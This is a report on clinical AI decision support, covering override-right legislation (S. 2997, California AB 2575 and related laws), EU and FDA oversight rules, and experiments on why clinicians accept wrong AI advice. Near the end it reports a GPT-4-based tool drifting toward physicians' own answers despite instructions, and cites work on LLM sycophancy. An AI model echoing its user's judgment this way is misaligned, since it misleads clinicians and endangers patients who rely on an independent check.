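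Both are vignette studies whose participants did not hear rival experts or deliberate as a jury, so they show how lay people react rather than how courts rule. Still, clinicians who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to follow advice they doubt, particularly when it matches standard care.

When a patient sues a hospital or software developer over an AI's bad advice, the hospital or developer may be tempted to blame the clinician for not overriding it.

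### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025) deals mainly with employers. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

The *Right to Override Act* would cover almost any organisation that pays health professionals, including government bodies, school nurses' offices and health insurers. It would protect home health aides, insurance staff who decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and physicians who admit patients to a hospital that doesn't employ them. Its definition of the software is just as broad, covering algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so many rule-based alerts would count. The bill defines an override as a decision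 contrary to the output. This clearly covers rejecting the output outright, but may not cover a doctor who accepts half of the advice or waits for a cardiologist.

An employer that uses such software would need a policy that keeps the software from replacing a professional's independent judgment. The policy would have to let the professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The civil rights wording might help a doctor who rejected the caesarean calculator's estimate because it scored a patient lower for her race. Hard stops could fail the "timely" requirement. The compulsory phone call in the Philadelphia trial, for example, delayed treatment for some patients. The bill sets no time limit, so regulators or courts would have to decide how long a delay is reasonable.

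Employers would also have to train staff in how to use the software, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and where it may be biased. The bill sets no test of whether the training works. Each employer would need a committee to review its policies at least quarterly. The committee would have at least as many non-managers as managers and include any union that represents the staff.

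The bill's limits on sharing data are unusually strict. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing data on whether an identifiable professional, or a group small enough to identify, follows or departs from the software's output. The data could still be shared to tell a patient about a decision in their care, or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or another violation of law. These limits would make it harder for managers to rank staff by how often they follow the software. They might also rule out using individual left-in-red rates, as Penda does. An employer could still review how the software performs, but it might struggle to find and help a clinician who keeps rejecting good advice. The bill doesn't explain what counts as "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager could look at the log herself.

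Under the bill, employers could not punish a professional for overriding an AI output as the policy allows. Prohibited punishments include dismissal, a more burdensome schedule, a lost promotion, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. A separate provision protects people who complain about violations, testify, or discuss a possible violation with a colleague. The main protection covers only overriding, so it would not help a nurse whose employer disciplines her for following wrong advice.

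Two federal departments would share enforcement. The Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about policies, training and data, and could impose civil penalties. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the burden of proof in an aviation whistleblower law. The worker need only show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without it.

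A worker could also sue in federal court, even if she had signed an arbitration agreement. She could win up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override. State attorneys general could sue too.

The bill explicitly gives her no protection if a patient sues for malpractice or negligence over care she provided by overriding the software. It would remove the threat from her employer but not the legal risk that the mock jurors illustrate.

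### California's AB 2575

AB 2575 dealt with both employers and liability, but it did not become law. It first failed in the Senate on 28 August 2026, with 18 votes for, 10 against and 12 senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). It needed 21 votes to pass. Senators agreed to reconsider, and both houses approved an amended version on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Two-thirds of each house could still overturn the veto, but legislators rarely do so.

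The final text of California's bill, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, covered AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on" her override of the AI or her reliance on it, which would have removed any incentive to choose one over the other. But the word "solely" would have made retaliation much harder to prove than under the federal bill, because an employer that could show a second genuine reason might win.

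Under the bill, she would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice and follow her employer's written policies, except any policy that required staff to accept the software's output. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who had the power to investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue.

The liability provision in AB 2575 concerned a defence called superseding cause, in which a defendant argues that it isn't liable because a later event broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. For example, AI software labels an ECG normal when it shows atrial fibrillation, a doctor accepts the label, and the patient has a stroke. If the patient sues the developer and the hospital, either might argue that the doctor's failure to catch the error relieves it of liability. California already prevents defendants from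 arguing that an AI acted autonomously and caused the harm by itself. The bill would also have prevented anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause.

This would not have made developers and hospitals automatically liable. They could still have disputed that the software caused the stroke, shown that they had clearly warned of its limits, or argued that the doctor was partly at fault. A jury might then have assigned 40% of the blame to the doctor and 60% to the developer, whereas a successful superseding-cause defence would have left the developer with none. The provision did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed caregivers, so the patient could still have sued the doctor.

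### The veto and the laws that remain

Newsom objected mainly to the Labor Commissioner's role. According to Nonalgorithmic, he wrote that the bill would have the office decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond its expertise. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that he considered the "solely based on" test impractical. He praised the bill's aims and encouraged legislators to try again. His message did not discuss the liability provision, so it is unclear from the veto whether he would accept that provision in a separate bill.

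The final text tried to answer the first objection by stating that the Commissioner had to rule only on why the employer had acted, not on whether the worker had met the standard of care. That works if a hospital gives a reason unrelated to the override, such as repeated lateness. If the hospital claims that it disciplined a nurse because her override was dangerous, the Commissioner could compare how it had treated other staff, but would find it hard to judge whether that reason was genuine without some view on whether the override was dangerous. A new bill could have a clinical panel advise the Commissioner on such cases.

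Newsom did sign AB 1979, by Assembly member Mia Bonta, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that health facilities and practices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs care. They also may not use AI alone to perform clinical functions that require a licence. Professional licensing boards can act on violations, but AB 1979 lacks AB 2575's specific protection against retaliation. It is also unclear what the law will change in practice. World Journal reports that neither Bonta's spokesman nor the nurses' union gave an example of a current use of AI that the law would prohibit.

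Another new law, SB 947, may indirectly help some clinicians from July 2027. Holland & Knight explain that employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss someone based only on the output of automated software, and that a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital used software to score nurses on how often they followed AI advice, a low score alone might not justify a warning, but the hospital could add a supervisor's review that criticised the same overrides.

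### The objection about cost and litigation

Hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed AB 2575, so clinicians were divided. Some of the opponents' objections concerned paperwork. The March version would have required employers to give staff detailed information about a tool whenever staff used it or viewed its output, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026). By June, the bill would have required only a shorter summary on request, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). The final version required neither.

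The cost estimates came before that last change. Capitol Weekly reports that the state's public health department expected to spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year and the Labor Commissioner's office $3 million to $7 million. Some of this money would have paid for checking that facilities complied with the bill and for tracking data on each AI system, so the final version would probably have cost less. While the disclosure rules were still in the bill, one supporter, the campaign group Oakland Privacy, argued that the law should err on the side of more information in matters of life and death, although it was open to streamlining.

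The objection about discipline is harder to dismiss. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter to senators, warned that hospitals would face liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, and the final text let an employer cite a failure to meet it. The hospital association's *Bill Tracker* says the bill prohibits adverse action against a worker who overrides the software, even when a patient is harmed. That would be true only if the override were the sole basis for the action. Still, a hospital with a sound clinical reason for the action might have had to defend its decision before the Commissioner, which takes time and lawyers.

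Some evidence also supports the opponents' worry about safety. Penda's officers rejected far more good advice than bad, and a law that protects overriding in general will protect many bad overrides. Supporters can answer that clinicians who fear punishment will hold back good overrides as well as bad ones. Neither side has measured how a legal right to override changes the balance between the two.

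AB 2575 let workers complain to a state office, whereas S. 2997 would let them bring federal lawsuits for triple damages and would very likely produce more litigation. AB 2575's liability provision might have kept developers and hospitals in cases they could otherwise have escaped. Supporters respond that whoever builds or chooses a tool should not be able to put all the blame on the nurse who used it. The provision mostly affected who pays an injured patient's costs, which somebody has to bear either way.

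Opponents added that California could not afford to slow AI down while the federal government was cutting health spending. They could point to a 2023 estimate, cited by Capitol Weekly, that wider use of AI would lower total health spending by 5% to 10% a year. But that figure covers AI across the whole health system, and the coalition's letter gave no estimate of how much of the saving AB 2575 would have prevented.

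### Human review in EU and US product rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that gave a nurse a dismiss button but no authority to act on her decision could fall short of this requirement. Neither article, however, prohibits an employer from disciplining her for an override.

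These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can fall outside that category, and so avoid FDA regulation, if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses a medical image or signal cannot qualify. The program that reads the seventy-year-old man's ECG is therefore a device. A separate program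 that recommends an anticoagulant based on his age and recorded diagnoses may not be, provided it shows the doctor the guideline and the facts it used.

The EU duty and the FDA condition therefore apply to different software. An ECG reader sold in Europe as high-risk AI will have to let the doctor override it. The FDA condition requires only that the doctor can check the software's reasoning, and only if the developer wants to stay outside device regulation. The FDA doesn't regulate how long appointments last, so software can meet the condition even if doctors rarely have time to read its explanation.

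## Why clinicians accept wrong AI advice

A doctor who has the authority to reject an AI's advice may still follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have proposed several reasons. She may start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little. She may check the case less carefully because the software has already assessed it, or because she expects the software to be right. The advice may be hard to verify, she may be too busy to try, or she may feel that the decision is no longer hers alone. Experiments with clinicians have tested some of these explanations far better than others.

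### The mammography experiment

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

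| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Their accuracy differed more when it was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The middle column measures accuracy with the right answer on the screen, not unaided skill, so part of the gap between the two columns is help from right suggestions and only the rest is harm from wrong ones.

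The supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. A radiologist who compared them with the images would have found no reason to doubt them, and so less reason to check the next one. But all 27 radiologists saw the same run, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their accepting wrong suggestions later. The vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that early correct advice has this effect. Its first four recommendations were right, yet only 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one, compared with 50% acceptance across all the wrong recommendations. Four cases may be too few to build much confidence, or the fifth case may have been an easy one.

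The size of the effect that Dratsch and colleagues found doesn't transfer to practice. Their supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. When errors are rarer, a radiologist has fewer chances to be misled, but she may also check less and miss a larger share of them. Knowing that the patient is real may make her look harder. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they would follow four out of five wrong outputs at work.

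Evidence from actual screening is more reassuring. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some wrong AI advice, but not often enough to cancel the benefit.

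### Wrong advice from a person

Much of the harm from wrong AI advice may come from how doctors treat any second opinion when they are unsure, rather than from the special weight on machine advice that the term "automation bias" implies. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under either label. Choudhury and colleagues add that sizeable subgroups of both radiologists and physicians with less training in radiology followed the wrong advice repeatedly.

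Other research suggests that the source of advice does make some difference. Rosbach and colleagues cite findings that people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, but about 45% when it comes from an algorithm. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's figure. These numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the advice's label.

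*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of health professionals using AI. In two of them, participants with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

Even if wrong advice does equal harm whatever its source, AI can spread it further than a mistaken colleague can, because a faulty model gives poor advice everywhere it is used. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Doctors can also ask a colleague to explain her reasoning, but much decision-support software does not allow this.

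### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, even an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing pathology experts' tumour-cell estimates for 20 images with and without AI. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight (0.44) as the expert's own earlier figure (0.55).

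Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so moving towards advice is not in itself a bias. With AI, the experts' estimates did get closer to the truth on average. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, although not as far, which is the sign of anchoring. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. AI can improve the average estimate while making the clinical decision worse. At the 25% cut-off for DNA sequencing, its advice led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgments and overturn 38 right ones.

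Clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer, which protects them from wrong advice but also makes them dismiss correct advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues offered attachment to a first diagnosis as one of several possible explanations, but they did not test any of them.

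### Reduced checking

The best evidence that clinicians check less comes from an eye-tracking study, also described by Sánchez, of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of those cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same images without AI. Cancers missed this way were omission errors, since no prompt appeared for the readers to reject. The readers' eye movements changed when the prompts were wrong, but not when the prompts were right. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a reader would normally see.

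A clinician who changes an answer after seeing AI output may still be checking the evidence, for example by returning to the image after a prompt. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their readings of mammograms. When they changed the category, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and roughly as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who becomes more confident because the AI agrees with her may have learned nothing new about the patient.

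Clinicians can also fail to use evidence in front of them that contradicts the AI. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees each read four children's medical records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, they had software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a conclusion. The researchers accidentally left a sentence in one record stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Only two of the six participants who saw the software's suggestion made the right decision, but only three of the six who read the record without the software did, so the software probably did not cause most of the wrong decisions.

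### High expectations

A clinician who expects the software to be right has less reason to question it. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants who were more eager to use AI beforehand gave its individual recommendations higher trust ratings. Their general trust in AI made no clear difference after adjustment for other factors. In Jackson and colleagues' review, two studies found that clinicians with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less, one found that clinicians with more trust in technology agreed with it more, and one found no effect. None tested whether these attitudes affected accuracy. Clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI may therefore accept more of its advice in general, not wrong advice in particular.

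Clinicians' trust in AI can fall quickly once they see poor output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in hand and arm X-rays. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, started at 4.1 among students and 3.9 among qualified radiographers. After three examinations each, it had fallen to 3.4 and 3.2 among those who finished. The researchers hadn't revealed the correct diagnoses, so participants had probably noticed some of the errors themselves.

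In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they lost points for accepting a wrong one. High expectations of the AI therefore can't fully explain why they accepted so many wrong recommendations. Many may have stopped expecting the AI to be right but still been unable to tell which recommendations were wrong.

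### Advice that is hard to verify

Some advice is much easier to check than other advice. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with several illnesses takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with finding cancers and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that the trials did not test this.

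An experiment on ear infections offers indirect support. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 181 Swedish primary care doctors and 78 medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented AI probabilities that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of them. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on those three photographs it fell from 41% to 25%. Those three were already harder than the other 18, on which unaided accuracy was 67%.

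Rainey and colleagues' AI made its errors on easier images. Before seeing its output, participants were right on 62% of the examinations that the AI got wrong and 49% of those it got right. Its wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 16 in the ear study. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the tasks and participants differed and the radiographers first judged single images and later whole examinations. But the difference fits the idea that wrong advice lowers accuracy most when clinicians cannot tell on their own that it is wrong.

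Participants in the ear study were also poor at telling good advice from bad when the AI disagreed with them. Disagreement seems to have changed their answers about half the time, whether or not the AI was right. Without AI, they correctly diagnosed the three photographs with misleading AI advice 322 times, but they gave a wrong answer in 174 of those cases (54%) after seeing the AI's probabilities. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the correct one in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). This second figure is approximate, because the counts for right advice don't quite match the accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper. Some participants would also have changed their answers on a second look without AI, but no group saw the photographs twice without it, so the study can't show how many.

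Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI's advice was wrong. On the three misleading photographs, their confidence averaged 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the AI's probabilities, although they were wrong more often afterwards. In the autism study, participants were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. A clinician who double-checks only when she feels unsure would miss many of these errors.

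In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants' trust ratings differed less between right and wrong recommendations in cases they considered difficult. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. Properly testing whether clinicians accept wrong advice because it is hard to check would require an experiment that varied how easy the same wrong advice was to check.

### Workload and time pressure

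A busy clinician might rely on AI to save effort. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts overturned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice equally often in both conditions, in 19 of 280 decisions with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when time was short.

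There were only 38 such mistakes in total, too few to reliably detect a change in how often they happened. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was smaller with the AI's help (12.2 points) than without it (15.3 points), so time pressure was not a reason to avoid the AI.

Evidence from outside medicine on the effect of time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it made people rely on automation more and another in which it made them rely on it less. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations with a 45-second limit and 49.5% without one, but the two groups also saw different cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

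A ten-second timer in a quiet online task poorly reproduces the conditions of a clinic. Clinicians are usually short of time because they have too many patients, and they also deal with interruptions and tiredness. A doctor at the end of a long shift may stop checking the AI's advice altogether, which the online task would not show.

### Diffused responsibility

When a company builds the software, a hospital buys it and a doctor uses it, each may feel less responsible for the result. Sánchez contrasts this with an unaided diagnosis, which can be attributed to one licensed clinician. A doctor who feels she shares the blame with the software might check its advice less carefully.

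Of the proposed explanations, responsibility has the weakest support from experiments with clinicians. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, researchers most often examined expertise, explanations of the AI's advice, whether the advice was correct, and attitudes to AI. Most of the experiments also used written cases or stored images, so participants could not harm a patient or face a complaint. Researchers could test the effect of responsibility by telling half of the participants that they will have to justify each decision to a senior colleague, then comparing how much wrong advice each half accepts.

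Doctors who do feel protected by the software may be mistaken, because agreeing with a wrong AI gave radiologists little protection in the mock-juror experiment.

### How much experience helps

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some with false alarms from AI. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, while very experienced readers did so 19 times in both cases. With so few readers in each group, one unusually cautious or trusting person could change the result.

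Several other experiments point the same way:

- In the radiography study, wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33% and 19%).
- In the pathology study, reliance on the AI fell with each step up in experience. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the model puts experts with more than 15 years' experience about 0.18 below those with less than five.
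- In the autism study, trainees made the wrong decision all four times that the software was wrong. Clinicians who had completed their medical training were right in four of six such decisions.

In the ear study, however, whether experience made doctors more resistant to wrong advice depends on the measure. On the misleading photographs, students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors lost slightly more in percentage points, but they lost about a third of their starting accuracy, while the students lost about half.

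Experience may also make clinicians reject correct advice. When the autism software was right, trainees made the correct decision 11 times out of 16 and trained clinicians 9 times, although these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. But in five of the ten studies that examined clinicians' decisions, experts followed AI advice less often overall, and the other five found no clear relationship. AI improved performance more for non-experts in six studies and more for experts in two, and it had similar effects on both groups in nine.

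Clinical experience is different from knowledge of AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which deliberately wrong suggestions misled physicians who had all completed a course in AI.

### Clinicians who resist the advice

Some clinicians rely on AI very little. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images. The dermatologists followed correct AI advice more than wrong advice, but mostly relied on their own judgment. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Low reliance alone doesn't prove aversion, since a specialist may have good reason to trust her own judgment.

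A British experiment on antibiotics also found little sign of automation bias. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, by the research network CAMO-Net, describes how 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided in written cases whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Most decisions were similar with and without AI, and CAMO-Net reports that clinicians could identify and ignore wrong recommendations. It does not report how often they did so, which makes the result hard to compare with other experiments.

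In the antibiotic study, clinicians were more likely to follow the AI when it advised against switching a patient off a drip. In interviews, they described a culture of caution in prescribing. Wrong advice may therefore be more persuasive when it recommends the option that feels safer. Staying on a drip unnecessarily also harms the patient, and an average across all cases could hide this harm.

Clinicians have also resisted AI advice in live care, at Penda and elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, and patients' outcomes did not change.

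The study by Choudhury and colleagues is the clearest contrast. Its participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations but more than 80% of the right ones, so they did not accept advice indiscriminately. They also had little chance to rely on specialist skill. Most were nurses judging diagnoses in short primary care cases, and the researchers said they were not testing participants' ability to diagnose. Participants came from an online survey panel, and the researchers did not verify their professional credentials.

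### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments by how often the advice was wrong and how clinicians responded. The measures in the last column differ between experiments, so the column can't be used to rank the experiments.

| Experiment | Participants and task | How often the advice was wrong | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40, after ten right | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |
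| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Overturned a right judgment in 7% of all decisions |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 students and radiographers, X-rays | 9 of 21 | Accuracy fell by about 5 points |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students, eardrums | 3 of 21 | Accuracy fell by 16 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees, autism referral | 2 of 8 cases | 6 of 10 decisions wrong |
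| CAMO-Net | 42 clinicians, antibiotics | Not reported | Clinicians could ignore it; no rate given |
| Küper and colleagues, in Choudhury and colleagues | 223 dermatologists, skin images | Not reported | Low overall reliance on AI |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians, primary care cases | 11 of 21 | Accepted 50% |

Skill at the particular task probably explains some of the variation. Dermatologists classify skin conditions every day, whereas many of the nurses would not normally choose between diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues' review supports this, but its mixed results on expertise suggest that skill is only part of the explanation. Confidence may matter too, since in one study in the review, more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

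Where the errors come from may matter just as much. In 12 of the 45 studies in the review, researchers controlled what a simulated AI recommended. Dratsch, Hedman and Choudhury and their colleagues also chose the AI's wrong answers, and participants often followed them. Rosbach and Rainey and their colleagues used working models that made their own mistakes, and found smaller effects. Researchers who invent an error are likely to make it plausible, whereas a real model sometimes fails on an image that a person finds easy. The autism software was also a working model, and it misled every trainee who saw its wrong suggestions, but only four decisions were involved.

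The review can't settle the matter, partly because only 13 of its 45 studies analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only two directly measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which would exclude the mammography, pathology, aneurysm, eye-tracking and autism experiments. Small samples make those results less reliable, but leaving them out removes much of the evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Only two of the studies in the review took place in real clinical settings, so it is unclear whether clinicians at work behave more like the dermatologists or the nurses.

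## How the display and timing of advice change reliance

A hospital can change when its clinicians see an AI's advice and what appears beside it, even though it cannot quickly make them more experienced or less busy. Researchers have tested four such changes: asking clinicians for their own judgment first, explaining the advice, withholding advice that is probably wrong, and warning clinicians when an error is likely. All four aim to reduce overreliance, but each can also reduce the benefit clinicians get from good advice.

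### Asking for the clinician's judgment first

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the case may look mainly for findings that fit it. If she has to record her own diagnosis first, she will at least notice when the two differ.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving AI advice before and after physicians answered. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case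 and their answers into the software and could revise their answers.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice first averaged 85%. Those who first worked without it averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

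This is only weak support for showing the AI first, because the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' own 75%. When an adviser is more accurate than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them follow it more will raise their average. The trial contained no planted errors and did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so it can't show what either order does when the AI is wrong. One hint of harm is that, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (8% of the total) after they saw the AI, though they rose in 52.

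The software's second opinion was also less independent than it looked, because the software received the physician's answers along with the case and shifted towards them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. If the software repeats a physician's mistake, she may take it as confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes the same feedback loop and suggests recording both judgments before either can influence the other, although it did not test this. The software could, for example, analyse the record in the background and hide its answer until the physician has entered hers.

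Even with this flaw, answering first and then consulting the AI raised scores by about seven points. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, access to plain GPT-4 barely helped. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to their software's structured comparison of the two opinions. That may be right, but the physicians in the two trials also differed in their experience with AI. Only 8% in the newer trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

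### How physicians could resist errors and still defer

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did separate right advice from wrong. It tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. The figures here come from the preprint; Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

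Each physician looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. In half of the experimental conditions, physicians gave a diagnosis first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In the other half, they saw the suggestion from the start and were asked to reconsider after it was hidden.

Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and their final accuracy did not differ between those who saw the AI's suggestion first and those who answered first. But the order did matter for how many physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as giving correct answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first with an explanation written by an LLM than when the physician answered first.

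These findings can both be true because they come from different conditions. Xu and colleagues found the resistance among physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told MIT News that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may have no diagnosis of their own to check it against.

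The findings are also based on different measures. Accuracy is based on the number of correct answers, and deference on the number of people classed as "deferential." A physician can be classed that way for missing only the two or three photographs on which her AI was wrong, so a change too small to affect average accuracy can move several people into that category.

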